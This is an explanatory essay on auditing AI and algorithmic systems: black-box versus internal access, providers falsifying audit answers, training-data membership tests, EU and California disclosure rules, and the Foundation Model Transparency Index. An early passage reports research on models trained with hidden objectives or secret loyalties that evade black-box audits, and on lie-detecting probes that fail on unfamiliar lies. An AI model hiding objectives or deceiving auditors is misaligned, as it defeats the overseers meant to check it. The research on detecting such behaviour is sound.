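Black-box tests can reveal a failure, but they cannot rule one out unless the auditor tries every input. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might compare its answers to conservative and liberal users for weeks and still be unable to rule out pandering. It would be much better evidence if the auditor could examine the model's activations and found nothing that distinguished the two kinds of user. Even that would not be conclusive, because the tools for reading activations might have missed the difference.

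Access to the weights also lets auditors check explanations. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that black-box explanation methods often fail to identify what caused a decision, and that a dishonest company can exploit them to make a harmful decision look acceptable.

Companies reply that deeper access could leak their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses on the company's servers without copying the weights, or having them work on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities on similar terms.

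Researchers can test how much access helps auditors by playing an auditing game, in which one team builds a secret into a model and others try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and gave the model to four teams that did not know what the objective was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. This is weak evidence because it comes from four teams and one model, and it does not show whether the weights or the data mattered more, since the successful teams had both. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits largely failed to expose models with a secret loyalty to one politician, but screening the training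 data picked out planted examples.

Goyal and colleagues compared access with more data and more computing power, the other things an auditor can ask for. They measured fairness gaps and also tested their probes on two tasks that involve deception.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and a larger probe; deeper access rarely helped much |
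| Notice when a provider reports a false answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Deeper access, including the layer nearest the input |
| Notice when a language model is lying | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer; further layers added little |

The score on the deception tasks is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. When the provider falsified answers and the probe received only a yes or a no, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of questions. This makes sense because a bare "yes" contains no information about where it came from. A provider would find it much harder to invent consistent internal numbers to go with a false answer.

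In detecting lies, more training data could partly make up for a lack of access. Probes trained on 3,000 conversations without access to any internal layer scored 0.90 on average, while probes trained on 100 conversations with access to one layer scored 0.92. With both the layer and 3,000 conversations, the score was 0.98. But the training conversations all contained the same kind of lie, in which the model had been instructed to deceive. On other kinds, probes with full access and all the data averaged 0.67, and on one kind the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often lowered these scores slightly.

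The false-answer task used small artificial classifiers. The lie detector also did poorly on unfamiliar lies, which is a serious weakness because an auditor won't know in advance how a system might deceive. The results still show why a single rule about access would suit auditors badly. More files help most with measuring the lender's approval gap, but an auditor who suspects the lender of falsifying files should ask to see inside the model.

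### Remedies and their costs

Auditors who cannot inspect a model's internals can make manipulation harder in other ways, such as finding out independently what a good model should answer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditor who holds a private collection of cases with known outcomes, such as past borrowers who did or did not repay. A provider that falsifies answers to look fair will tend to get more of these cases wrong than a competent model should, so the auditor can treat a high error rate as a warning. The cases have to stay private because a provider that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest.

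The researchers tested this on census records and photographs of celebrities. Falsified answers could conceal differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The amount a provider could conceal without being caught fell to almost nothing as the auditor's sample grew towards 5,000, but only when the task was to recognise whether someone was smiling. Honest models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more mistakes, and a provider can hide false answers among them. Lending is probably a hard task, because nobody can predict very accurately who will repay. The auditor would also have to keep paying for new cases as providers learned about the old ones.

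Another remedy is to compare two sources of the system's answers, as the West Virginia researchers did when they took Volkswagen's cars onto the road. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) compare what a company tells auditors through a special interface with what the public sees, to detect fairwashing (making an unfair system look fair). They prove that without a second source, an auditor cannot detect falsified answers that satisfy the fairness rule, no matter how many questions it asks. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found that the data TikTok officially gave them differed significantly from what its public interface showed.

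An auditor can compare the two sources even if they don't match perfectly. An employer's audit interface might state each candidate's gender, while the CVs contain only names. The researchers simulated a provider whose real model gave women the favourable result 24% as often as men, far below the 80% required by the four-fifths rule. The provider falsified just enough answers to pass. The auditor guessed each person's gender from their first name and was right 94.2% of the time. It used 127 of its 750 questions to compare the two sources, which gave it a 70% chance of catching the provider.

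Each question the auditor uses for comparison leaves one fewer for measuring the gap. The auditor also needs an independent estimate of how often its guesses are wrong, because a provider could otherwise blame its false answers on the auditor's bad guesses. The provider must also be unable to recognise the auditor among its ordinary users. Auditors can arrange this fairly easily on a social network, but a lender sends its decisions privately to each applicant, so the auditor would need either applicants willing to share their letters or the legal power to contact them.

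Meta could see what the regulators in Japan were searching for. Godinot and colleagues propose a way to hide an auditor's questions. The auditor and the lender first agree on a large pool of cases, say 2,000 applicants with 1,000 from each group. The lender runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so that it cannot change them afterwards. The auditor then fetches 400 answers by private information retrieval, which lets someone read entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit.

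Suppose the gap in the pool is also 0.12. Altering 1% of the answers, which was enough before, would reduce the pool's gap to 0.10, but the lender would still fail about half the time when audited on a random 400 applicants from the pool. To pass reliably, it would have to remove nearly all of the gap. That could mean altering as many as 0.12 × 1,000 = 120 answers, or 6% of the pool, and 50 control questions would then have about a 95% chance of exposing the changes, compared with 39% when 1% of the answers are altered.

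On real data the improvement was smaller. The researchers calculated the chance that an auditor with 50 controls would catch a provider that hid half of its gap. In the records behind the COMPAS debate, with race as the protected characteristic, hiding the questions raised this chance from 68% to 90%. For gender in a set of credit card defaults, it rose from 20% to 36%. In a collection of social media posts, where the gap between languages was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

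The cryptography is fast, since fetching an answer takes about a millisecond from a small database and less than four seconds from one of 8 gigabytes. But the lender has to process five times as many cases, and the regulator needs the power to make the lender take part. Both sides can see the pool, so a lender could still treat everyone in it better than its other applicants. To hide the questions completely, the auditor would have to encrypt them and the model would have to work on encrypted data, which is slow and often requires changes to the model. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, also tend to need a lot of computing and the provider's cooperation.

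Hiding the questions also does little good without control questions. In the COMPAS example, the chance of catching the provider is 90% with 50 controls but only 21% with five. The auditor therefore needs real decisions from somebody other than the lender, and applicants are the obvious source. Requiring lenders to give every applicant a dated, written decision would cost them very little and would let auditors compare those decisions with the lender's answers.

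## Can outsiders find out what data a system was trained on?

People whose writing, photographs or medical records go into a model's training data usually receive no record of it, unlike a rejected loan applicant, who can use a dated letter to prove what the lender decided. They and their auditors therefore need other ways to find out what data the provider used.

Gaps in training data are a common source of bias, but outsiders have other reasons to ask what the data contains. AI researchers and campaign groups told a US appeals court in 2026 that undisclosed data can hide personal information, copyrighted or illegal material, and benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Benchmark contamination means a test's questions have leaked into the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems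 in a 100-question test without having seen them, but 20 of the questions were in its training data with their answers. It will get those 20 right, plus about 48 of the other 80, and an auditor who doesn't know about the leak will report a score of 68%.

Open data makes such problems much easier to find. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory was able to identify more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image generators, because anyone could download the links. When the data are secret, an outsider can test the model for traces of a particular text, inspect the data under a court's supervision, ask the provider for a proof of how it trained the model, or rely on what the provider publishes.

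### How a membership test works

Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how a target model's predictions on its training records differed from its predictions on other records. They tested this on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, using data that included hospital discharge records. The result can itself be sensitive, because if a model was trained on a hospital's patient records, anyone in its training data must have been a patient there.

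With a language model, the usual test measures how well the model predicts a text:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token given the tokens before it. A model tends to have a lower loss on text it was trained on, so the tester concludes that the text was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold. Some texts, such as standard legal disclaimers, are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them. Testers can allow for this by subtracting another model's loss on the same text, one of several methods that *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes.

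These tests work poorly on large language models. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) explains that the training data are so vast, and so similar to texts the developers did not use, that any sign that a text was used is hard to isolate. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compared tests mainly on OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training data, so the researchers knew which texts had been used. They matched the used and unused texts on three characteristics, because otherwise a test can appear to work when it is only distinguishing old texts from new ones. The best test scored 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Curated mathematical data was much easier to detect than anything else.

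Even a better test would mislead people looking for something rare. Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 of its articles, of which an AI company used 100. The test catches 60% of the used articles and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. That makes 60 correct results and 495 false alarms, so the chance that a positive result is right is

60 / (60 + 495) ≈ 11%

If the company had used half the articles, about 92% of the same test's positive results would be correct. But the newspaper doesn't know what share the company used, since that is what it is trying to find out. If the share were 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.03% for 95% of positive results to be correct.

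### Why a positive result is not proof

The newspaper also has no reliable way to measure the false alarm rate, which is how often the test flags an article the model has not trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this would require versions of the same model trained without the article. No outsider knows the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model costs far too much. The newspaper could try the test on articles published after the model's release, but those differ from the older ones in subject and vocabulary.

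Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests also frequently flag examples that were not used in training but closely resemble ones that were. They imagine an investigator who presents a positive result to a judge, and a company that discredits the investigator by showing that the same test flags similar examples it never used. This objection is strong in a copyright case, where it matters whose text the company copied. It is much weaker for benchmark contamination, because training on a close paraphrase of a benchmark question still gives a model an unfair advantage.

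A company can also try to refute a positive result with its own records. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows how a model's owner could construct a training log that omits the disputed example but leads to almost the same model. The owner replaces the example with others that change the model's parameters in nearly the same way. Teodora Baluta and colleagues replied that the small errors this introduces grow during training, and that such a log can fail if the verifier requires an exact match. A judge should therefore be careful with the company's log as well as with the newspaper's test.

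Zhang and colleagues recommend evidence whose false alarm rate people can calculate. For example, the newspaper could invent 1,000 random sentences, hide one of them on its website, and keep the other 999 secret. If the model later assigns a higher probability to the published sentence than to any of the others, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 1,000. The planted sentence, called a canary, has to be online before the company collects its data, so it can't help an author whose books the company has already copied.

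A long passage that a model reproduces word for word is also good evidence that it was trained on that text. The *New York Times* attached 100 examples to its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI. Such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, although the model may have learned the passage from a copy on another website. A model's failure to reproduce a text proves little, because models do not memorise most of their training data and companies filter their models' output.

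### Inspection through the courts

A lawsuit can give outsiders access to the training data. In 2024, authors who were suing OpenAI agreed with the company that their lawyers could search the data on a computer without internet access, in a secure room at its San Francisco office. The lawyers for the *Times* and other newspapers searched on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. They told the court that after they had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers erased the results stored on one machine. Much of the material could be recovered, but without the file names and folders that made it useful. The newspapers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results on purpose, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

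Inspection can also reveal how a company got its data, which no test of the model can do. When authors sued Anthropic, the company's records and its employees' testimony showed that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and had also bought and scanned millions of printed books. In 2025 the judge ruled that training on the books was lawful, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

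Evidence obtained through a lawsuit is probably the strongest outsiders can get, but few can get it. The lawsuit has to survive long enough to produce the evidence, and it takes experts and lawyers whom most individual writers could not afford. Confidentiality orders usually prevent those who gain access from telling anyone else what they saw.

### Proofs of training

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a less adversarial method in 2023. The provider saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used between each copy and the next. A verifier picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy.

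Suppose a provider divides its training into 1,000 intervals and secretly uses pirated books in ten of them. A verifier who repeats 100 intervals chosen at random has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten, but has to pay for a tenth of the original computing, which could be millions of dollars for a leading model. The repeated results also rarely match the originals exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. The verifier therefore has to allow for small discrepancies, and a provider could hide a small amount of extra data within that allowance.

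The verifier in this scheme sees the data, which many providers would refuse to allow. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the model was trained on data the provider had committed to in advance, without revealing that data, but producing the proof takes an enormous amount of computation. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that proving a single training step took about 15 minutes for a network with 10 million parameters, and large chatbots have many thousands of times as many. Such a proof also wouldn't show that the provider obtained the data lawfully. A provider that kept no records during training can't produce a replay proof afterwards.

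### Has the model forgotten?

Outsiders face a similar problem when they want to check that data has been removed from a model. European law often entitles people to have organisations erase their personal data, but deleting a file from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the file, which costs roughly as much as the original training. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust the finished model instead.

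Suppose a woman asks a chatbot company to remove her old blog from its model, and the chatbot then says it knows nothing about the blog. The company may have removed the information, or it may have trained the model to refuse such questions or added a filter that blocks them. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that material supposedly removed from a model often returned when they stored the model's parameters at lower precision, a routine way to save memory. For one group of removal methods, models retained an average of 21% of the material before this step and 83% after it.

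The opposite answer would be no more conclusive, because a model honestly retrained without the blog might still be able to describe its contents if a newspaper had quoted it. Membership tests are too weak to settle the matter, and inspecting the parameters may not settle it either. Anvith Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that training with or without a given example can produce practically the same parameters, so an auditor has to verify how the company produced the model rather than examine the finished model.

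One way builders can make that easier is to split the training data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. To delete the blog, the company retrains only the model that used it, and an auditor can repeat that one run. This method usually reduces accuracy somewhat, because each model learns from less data.

### The EU's public summary

For most people, the provider's own account is the only evidence available. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty took effect. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is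 higher.

Providers have to fill in the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They must name large public datasets, describe licensed, scraped, user and synthetic data, and say how they removed illegal content. To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not ask for the exact mix of sources and accepts very broad size ranges, so a company that used 11 trillion tokens of text ticks the same box as one that used 100 trillion.

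The list of websites should be the most useful entry for copyright holders. Large providers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. If a provider scraped 10 million domains, it would list a million, and a small blog would probably be among the nine million left out. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about unlisted sites but does not require it. The EU's AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work.

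*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI as of January 2026. It graded four summaries from smaller providers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. The summary for Apertus, a model from a Swiss public research initiative, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while the Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered one yes-or-no question about its use of public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

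The big companies have since published their summaries. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The grades come from *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group in Dublin.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
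|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Other media | Images, audio, video | Images |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl; unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Websites scraped | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories | Kinds of site, such as maths sites; endings such as .com and .org |
| Users' data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT, subject to opt-outs | Yes, if users send feedback or allow it |
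| Models that produced synthetic data | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, plus unnamed others | Kinds of model only |
| Grades for transparency and usefulness | C+ and D+ | C and D+ |

Neither company names any websites. The Commission's notice gives "example.com" as a sample entry, so it can hardly have wanted a list of kinds of site, even though it asks for the domains in "summarised narrative form". In August the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the sites it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and readers can't tell from Anthropic's summary whether Reddit is in the data.

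Other entries are just as vague. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, is released in dated versions, and neither company says which ones it used. Anthropic lists "acquired physical texts", presumably scanned books, but doesn't say how many or which ones. OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so some of it must come from somebody else's crawl.

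The lab's grades are somewhat strict because its method treats optional entries as compulsory. But that doesn't explain the missing domain names, which are compulsory. The lab has now found 80 summaries, and lists 46 other models that seem to need one but don't have it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on openness, also finds that training data is among the things they disclose least. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission has begun to use its new powers and has demanded information from leading developers on matters including copyright compliance.

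### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 has required similar disclosures since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022, regardless of the developer's size. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that developers must cover, including the datasets' sources or owners, how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. The law sets no penalty, so to enforce it the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

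California's law asks only for a "high-level summary", and companies have disclosed little more than that. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which would be true of almost any large chatbot. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that Anthropic's first filing also stopped well short of describing particular datasets in detail.

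Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law days before it took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, takes its property without compensation and is too vague. It says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, like many other disclosures companies have to make, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal.

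In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He seems right on the evidence so far, since xAI has published a disclosure that names only broad groups of sources, and a rival could probably learn little from it. xAI has a stronger argument about what the state might demand later. When the appeals court heard the case on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

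The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The Institute for Law & AI warns that accepting xAI's free-speech arguments would also call into question California and New York laws that require AI developers to disclose how they manage safety risks, and perhaps ordinary disclosure rules in finance and health.

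## Why has opacity become so common?

xAI, which is fighting California's disclosure law, tied for last place in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities compile the Index, which is probably the best measure of how much AI companies tell the public. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots.) It shows that secrecy is widespread among these companies, but it is weaker evidence that secrecy is growing.

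### Are AI companies becoming more secretive?

The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model. About a third cover the resources used to build it, such as data and computing power; a third cover the model itself; and a third cover how people use it. Two researchers score each answer separately and then settle any disagreements, and the company can contest the result. The two scorers agreed on 89% of 1,300 answers in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

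The last column of the table averages the six companies that appear in every edition: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest | Same six companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 | 36 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (jointly), 85 | Adept, 33 | 54 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | 43 |

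Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to write reports. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) calculated in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that facts companies first released in this process added 14 points to the average.

The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. The researchers replaced or rewrote most of the questions, often to make them stricter, and left only nine questions unchanged. They also added four companies, whose scores averaged about 22. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell from 55 to 49, much less than the overall fall from 58 to 41. Of those nine, IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, improved a lot, while the other seven fell from 54 to 39 on average.

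Facts that a company disclosed one year and withheld the next are better evidence of growing secrecy. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and AI21 Labs said that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens. Neither company disclosed the same information for its 2025 model. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that the share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

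The Index measures what companies publish, not how auditable they are. A company gets a point for publishing its terms of use, which would be of little use to an auditor, but none for showing confidential files to a regulator. The Index also does not cover banks, insurers or welfare agencies.

### Registers and system cards

Some governments now publish lists of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and the Netherlands opened a national one in 2022. An entry typically describes what a system is for and who is responsible for it. That isn't enough to test the system, but it does tell people that the system exists. The parents in the Dutch childcare scandal didn't know that there was a risk model.

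These registers leave out many systems. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations and found only about 5% of them in the national register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. Britain made entries compulsory for its main departments in early 2024, but a parliamentary committee found that the register still had only 33 records in January 2025. The US federal inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses of AI but excluded the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

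AI companies now routinely publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and known risks. These can run to more than a hundred pages and are far more informative than anything the makers of Horizon or nH Predict volunteered. But companies choose what to put in them. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, which also help to sell the models. Only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model.

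### Trade secrets and public contracts

When a public agency buys software whose formula is a trade secret, it may make decisions it cannot explain. Rebecca Wexler described one such case in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Glenn Rodríguez had been in prison for 26 years for his part in a fatal robbery at 16, and had not broken a prison rule in the past ten years. In 2016 the parole board refused to release him, partly because COMPAS rated him a high risk for misconduct in prison. Neither he nor the board knew how COMPAS calculated the score.

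Rodríguez knew that one answer on his form was wrong: a member of staff had ticked "yes" when asked whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". To find out whether the mistake mattered, he compared his results with those of other prisoners, which was in effect a small black-box audit. One man's score had fallen from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when staff changed his answer to the same question from "yes" to "no". Nobody corrected Rodríguez's score before he faced the board again in January 2017.

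Criminal defendants began to meet such secrecy regularly in the 1990s, when the makers of DNA testing kits refused to reveal their methods and most courts let them. More recently, Michael Robinson, who was facing the death penalty in Pennsylvania, asked for the code of TrueAllele, a program that had matched his DNA to a bandanna found near the crime scene. Its developer, Mark Perlin, said that disclosure could put him out of business. The judge refused the request, noting that Perlin might otherwise decline to testify and so damage the prosecution's case. The prosecution needed Perlin's evidence, so it had little reason to challenge his secrecy. (The jury acquitted Robinson anyway.)

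To test the claim that disclosure would ruin such companies, Wexler looked at their competitors. STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, lets defence experts examine its code if they promise to keep it confidential, and claimed to have 54% of the American market. HunchLab, which sold crime forecasts to police forces, used openly published code and shared models with researchers. Its product manager said the prediction model took up only a tiny part of the company's time and that the value lay in gathering data and building a usable product. These are only two firms describing their own success, but they make it hard to believe that selling such software requires secrecy.

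Companies may also be avoiding criticism. In 2016 HunchLab's competitor PredPol published a general description of its method. Independent researchers used it to rebuild the method and showed that, given biased police records, it would keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods. New York City's medical examiner fought to keep the code of its DNA program, FST, secret. Its own staff had written the program with public money, so it had no competitors to fear.

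Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that this secrecy should be limited in criminal trials, and that criminal courts which recognise a trade secret privilege protect trade secrets more strongly than trade secret law itself does. Ram, another legal scholar, finds such secrecy pervasive in American criminal justice, from devices that locate phones to scores that predict reoffending.

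Trade secrecy explains only part of this opacity. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman sent 42 public-records requests in 23 states to see how much the public could learn about algorithms used by American state and local governments. The requests covered six programs used for purposes such as bail, policing and child protection. Only one government, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both a complete formula and a substantial account of how its developers had built it. The formula helps staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate.

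Exaggerated claims of trade secrecy obstructed Brauneis and Goodman, but the two did not consider such claims the biggest problem. Many agencies had never created useful records or had not required their suppliers to provide any. Such an agency has nothing informative to release, even if a court rejects every claim of secrecy. Allegheny County was in a much better position to answer because it owned its tool.

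### Buying a model without its records

Agencies end up with opaque AI partly because buying a finished product is easier than building one. A small county may have nobody who can develop a risk model, but a supplier can install one within months. Bunnell (2021) describes how private firms make many of the algorithms that American governments use, and how weak public-records laws and strong trade-secret protection help shield even flawed ones from scrutiny.

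A buyer can easily compare prices and watch a demonstration, but it may not notice that training records are missing until someone complains, perhaps years later, when it has already paid the supplier. If the supplier built its product on a model rented from another company, the supplier may not have the records itself.

Buyers who ask for information often get it. In the 2025 Index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with about 23 for the two that sell mainly to consumers and 30 for the seven that sell to both. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the risk if the model fails, so it has good reason to ask how the model was made. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the Index because customers had asked about transparency. Others said they tell customers more than they tell the public.

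The comparison is fragile because the first group has only four companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored just 39. Still, the comparison suggests that complex products can come with records. A large corporate customer can make disclosure a condition of the sale, but a county with one procurement officer has less bargaining power, and the people the county scores have none.

### Lawsuits over training data

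From 2023 to 2024, AI companies became more open on almost every subject in the Index. The exception was access to training data, where the score fell from 20% to 7%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the drop to legal risk, because disclosing training data can expose a company to claims if the data include copyrighted, private or illegal material.

Meta's experience fits this explanation. In February 2023, its paper on the first LLaMA model listed the sources of the training data, including Books3, a collection that included pirated books. That July, a group of authors sued Meta and used the paper as evidence. Later that month, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta may have had other reasons for disclosing less, but company lawyers almost certainly noticed that publishing sources gives potential claimants the evidence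 they need, while a rival that keeps its sources secret may never be sued.

A company with little to fear from legal claims can instead use disclosure to attract customers. IBM, which answered every question about data in 2025, advertises its models by pointing out that some others were trained on pirated material. Silence is therefore only weak evidence that a company has something to hide, since a cautious company might stay silent because it cannot be sure what billions of web pages contain.

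Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from reporting risks. If a company publishes a test in which its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, an injured user's lawyer can later argue that the company knew of the danger. The company could avoid creating that evidence by not running the test.

### Competition, in the companies' words

AI companies themselves usually blame competition. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in 2023, cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models and gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training data. In the 2025 Index, Anthropic's standard explanation for withholding information is "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It appears for 27 of the 100 questions. (The Index team drafted the report on Anthropic, and the company then commented on it.)

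Google gave more specific reasons for withholding information. It said that figures for computing power and the number of parameters "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". It also feared that details of its data could help someone plant harmful material in it. On environmental effects, it said that the industry had no standard way to measure them.

The argument about computing power is plausible. Researchers know roughly how a model's performance depends on its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, so a rival who knows two of these can often estimate the third. Wan and colleagues also observe that companies say the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. This fits the argument, because the leading companies have the most valuable secrets.

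For other facts, competition is a poor excuse. A rival would gain little from knowing which company supplied OpenAI's computing power in 2025, especially as OpenAI had answered the same question a year earlier, and it is hard to see how a rival could copy a model from the wages paid to the people who labelled its data. The companies have shown that they can disclose sensitive matters in general terms. Anthropic and Google both gave satisfactory answers to the Index's question about how they protect their models from theft, although they cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

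Wan and colleagues think companies differ in how much they disclose mainly by choice. IBM scored on all 34 questions about the resources behind its model, whereas Midjourney and Mistral scored on none. IBM's score shows that a company can answer these questions, but IBM probably had less to lose by answering than OpenAI would have had. IBM put the cost of building its model at $10 million, which is small by the standards of the leading developers, and it sells to businesses that value documentation.

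### What institutions gain by not knowing

In the cases so far, the owner of a secret knows something and withholds it. Institutions can also benefit if nobody inside them knows, or if nobody who knows has the power to act.

In April 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport from Beijing without the right import papers. The Dutch agriculture ministry ordered the airline KLM to destroy them, and KLM staff put them through a shredder. KLM later apologised and said that it had acted correctly under the rules but that the order was unethical. Dan Davies, a former bank analyst, uses this story in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) to illustrate what he calls an accountability sink. An organisation creates one when it hands a decision to a rule or procedure, so that people affected by the decision cannot reach anyone able to change it. KLM's staff were following an order,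 and the officials who had written the policy were not at the airport to see its effects.

In an accountability sink, blame falls on nobody in particular, whereas in a moral crumple zone it falls on an operator, such as the safety driver in Uber's test car. Davies doesn't think managers usually build sinks out of malice. No manager can consider every case personally, so large organisations need rules, which also protect junior staff from arguing with every customer. The rules become a problem when complaints cannot reach whoever sets them.

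A secret risk score suits this purpose well. The parole board could cite Rodríguez's score, the prison staff could say they had only filled in a form, and the company had made no decision about him. But a score isn't necessary, since KLM used a paper rule for the same purpose. If Davies is right, opening up the software would help Rodríguez only if somebody also had the power and duty to correct his score.

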